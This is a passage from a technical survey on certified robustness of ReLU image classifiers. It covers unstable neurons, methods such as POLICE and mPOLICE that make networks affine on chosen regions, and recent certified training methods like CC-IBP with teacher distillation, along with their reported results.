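| Xiao and colleagues | 99.3% | 86.0 / 48.4 | 1.5 / 4.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 99.0% | 96.6 / 92.1 | 46.3 / 68.7 | 0 / 52.5 |

At radius 0.3, the verifier did not prove any image robust, even though more than half of the neurons in the last network were stable. For a network with a twelfth as many parameters, it proved 60% of the images robust at this radius, compared with at most 36% for the other three methods.

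Combining the method with adversarial training had mixed results. In the largest network, the combination raised the share of proofs at radius 0.2 from 0.2% to 83.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. In one of the smaller networks, accuracy fell by 5.7 points and the share of proofs fell from 71% to 60%.

### Unstable neurons and lost accuracy

Certified training produces networks that are easy to verify, but they are often less accurate than adversarially trained networks, even on attacked images. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) compares several certified methods with adversarial training, using a strong collection of attacks to estimate robust error. On CIFAR-10, certified training had up to 25 percentage points more error on unaltered images and up to 15 points more on attacked ones. On Tiny ImageNet,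 a harder set of small photographs, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, where the best certified method had lower robust error than adversarial training.

They suggest that unstable neurons are partly responsible. The loose bounds on these neurons also allow hidden values that no real perturbation produces. If some of these values belong to another class, training restricts the network more than robustness requires.

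De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the number of unstable neurons and the gap in error both increased when they enlarged the perturbation ball, moved the classes closer together, or allowed perturbations in more directions. For the third change, they limited perturbations to k random perpendicular directions and increased k while keeping the maximum length fixed. On artificial data from two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, the gap in robust error reached 45 points.

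This evidence is only correlational. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that they can't vary the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed, so stabilising neurons might not restore the lost accuracy.

### Forcing one pattern on a chosen region

Penalties encourage large regions but don't guarantee them. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *POLICE*, instead force the network to be exactly affine on a chosen polytope. Because activation regions are convex, it is enough to give all the vertices the same pattern. Their method works through the network layer by layer:

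1. Compute each neuron's pre-activation at every vertex.
2. Let the vertices vote on whether the neuron should be on or off, with a tie counting as on.
3. Shift the neuron's bias just far enough for every vertex to have the chosen state.
4. Pass the vertices and the training data through the corrected layer and continue with the next one.

Training repeats this at every step and adjusts the weights by gradient descent as usual. After training, the last shifts become part of the biases, so the finished network runs as fast as any other. Equal signs at the vertices are sufficient for the network to be affine on the polytope. Balestriero and LeCun also call them necessary, but they are not, because neurons can switch without changing the formula for the output.

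To make the example network affine on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around x₀, we evaluate its neurons at the corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). There z₁₁ is −1, 1, 1 and 3, so the majority vote is on and we raise the bias by 1. The next three neurons need no change. With the new first layer, z₂₂ is −3, 1, −3 and 1. A tie counts as on, so we raise this neuron's bias by 3. The neuron was off at x₀ but is now on throughout the ball.

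The network is then affine on the ball but no longer robust. With c = 1 the score is 4x₂ − 2x₁ + 1, which is −3 at (2, 0), although the original network kept its class throughout the ball. Turning z₂₂ off instead would have required a shift of only −1 and given the score 4x₂ + 1, which is positive everywhere in the ball. Balestriero and LeCun note that the vote is arbitrary and that one could use margins instead. With either method, training must still make the predictions correct at the vertices.

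In their tests, which used regions with only one more vertex than the number of inputs, a training step took 1.4 to 6.6 times as long as without the constraint. An ℓ∞ ball around an image has far too many vertices for this method, but an ℓ₁ ball has few enough.

If POLICE were applied to two separate regions, it would also make the network affine on everything between them, so *mPOLICE* assigns a different pattern to each region. Shifting biases is no longer enough, because a neuron with a single input and a positive weight, for instance, can't be on from 0 to 1 and off from 2 to 3. mPOLICE finds the smallest change to the weights and biases that gives every vertex its assigned state.

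In its classification and regression examples, this added roughly 5 to 25% to the training time, and the overhead rose quickly with the width and depth of the network. In another test, a network was trained to approximate a sine curve while satisfying constraints on two intervals. Enforcing the constraints reduced the violation from 0.026 to 0.0008 but raised the mean squared error outside the intervals from 0.0044 to 0.0072. All of these experiments had one or two inputs, so they provide little evidence about the overhead for images.

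### What ordinary training does to the boundaries

Ordinary training may also move region boundaries away from the data, at least for a while. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* followed small networks as they learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in 6-by-6-pixel images. Over 20 epochs, the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary grew and then shrank. The abstract mentions only the increase.

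The same paper reports more regions around training points than around arbitrary points, whereas Novak and colleagues found fewer switches near training images. The two studies' networks and measurements differ too much to tell which result is more typical.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why linear regions might become less dense. It relates their density near the data to properties of the weight matrices that training may implicitly reduce, and it links lower density to robustness. How the density changes during training is still an open problem. Any reduction from ordinary training is too small for certification, since the radii afterwards are still tiny.

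### Do large regions limit what a network can learn?

A network computes a single affine function in each region, so it can't bend its decision boundary there. If training makes the regions too large, the network may be unable to separate classes whose boundary is curved. The less accurate of Lee and colleagues' two networks may be an example, because some of its regions contain both 1s and 7s. In their other network, all test images in the same region have the same label.

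The usual reply is that only the regions near the data need to be large, and that the network can still bend freely elsewhere. The regulariser of Croce and colleagues is consistent with this, because it acts only at training points and only up to the target distances. In their traffic-sign experiments, it lowered the test error from 12.3% to 11.2% with one hidden layer, but raised it from 11.3% to 12.8% with ten. The relaxed objective of Lee and colleagues seems to go further than necessary. In a two-dimensional test, it enlarged regions throughout the input space, while their original objective enlarged them mainly around the training points.

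The reply is convincing when the target distance is small compared with the distance between classes. When the two are similar, the boundary has to bend close to the data, where the regions should be large. De Bartolomeis and colleagues give the same explanation for why a larger ball or a smaller gap between classes leads to more unstable neurons. This may partly explain why the regulariser reduces accuracy so much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Region size accounts for only part of that loss, since adversarial training alone already lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10.

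### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval arithmetic as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. Interval bounds are looser than linear bounds, but they change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes them easier to optimise. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains how the leading methods combine these bounds with attacks. One of them, CC-IBP, calculates the loss from the mixture

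(1 − α) · (margin under attack) + α · (interval lower bound on the margin).

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives training on the bounds alone. Values in between give better combinations of accuracy and certified robustness.

De Palma improves CC-IBP by also training the network to imitate the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly and the percentage certified.

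| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | CC-IBP | CC-IBP with teacher | Accuracy of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 / 63.5 | 81.6 / 64.4 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 78.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 / 26.5 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4 / 13.6 | 28.6 / 14.1 | 40.3 |

The teachers are more accurate, but the verifier certified few of their predictions: 17.4% of the first 500 test images for the Tiny ImageNet teacher and at most 1.2% for the others. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy by 23 points. Networks with controlled Lipschitz constants do better at this radius, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there.

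For CIFAR-10 and radius 2/255, both numbers are far above the 64.6 and 45.8 that Croce and colleagues reached with their regulariser and adversarial training. The comparison isn't exact, because De Palma used a different network and allowed the verifier ten minutes per image. The leading methods no longer try to enlarge activation regions directly. Neurons may switch on or off inside the ball as long as the bound on the margin stays high. De Palma lists geometric penalties among the earlier approaches.

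IBP-R, one of the methods De Palma compared, is closer to the older idea. It combines adversarial training with a penalty on the area of the relaxations, which favours stable neurons. With a teacher, IBP-R reached 81.0% accuracy and certified 61.7% of the CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, slightly less than CC-IBP with a teacher. At 8/255 it was so much worse than the other methods that De Palma did not test it with a teacher.
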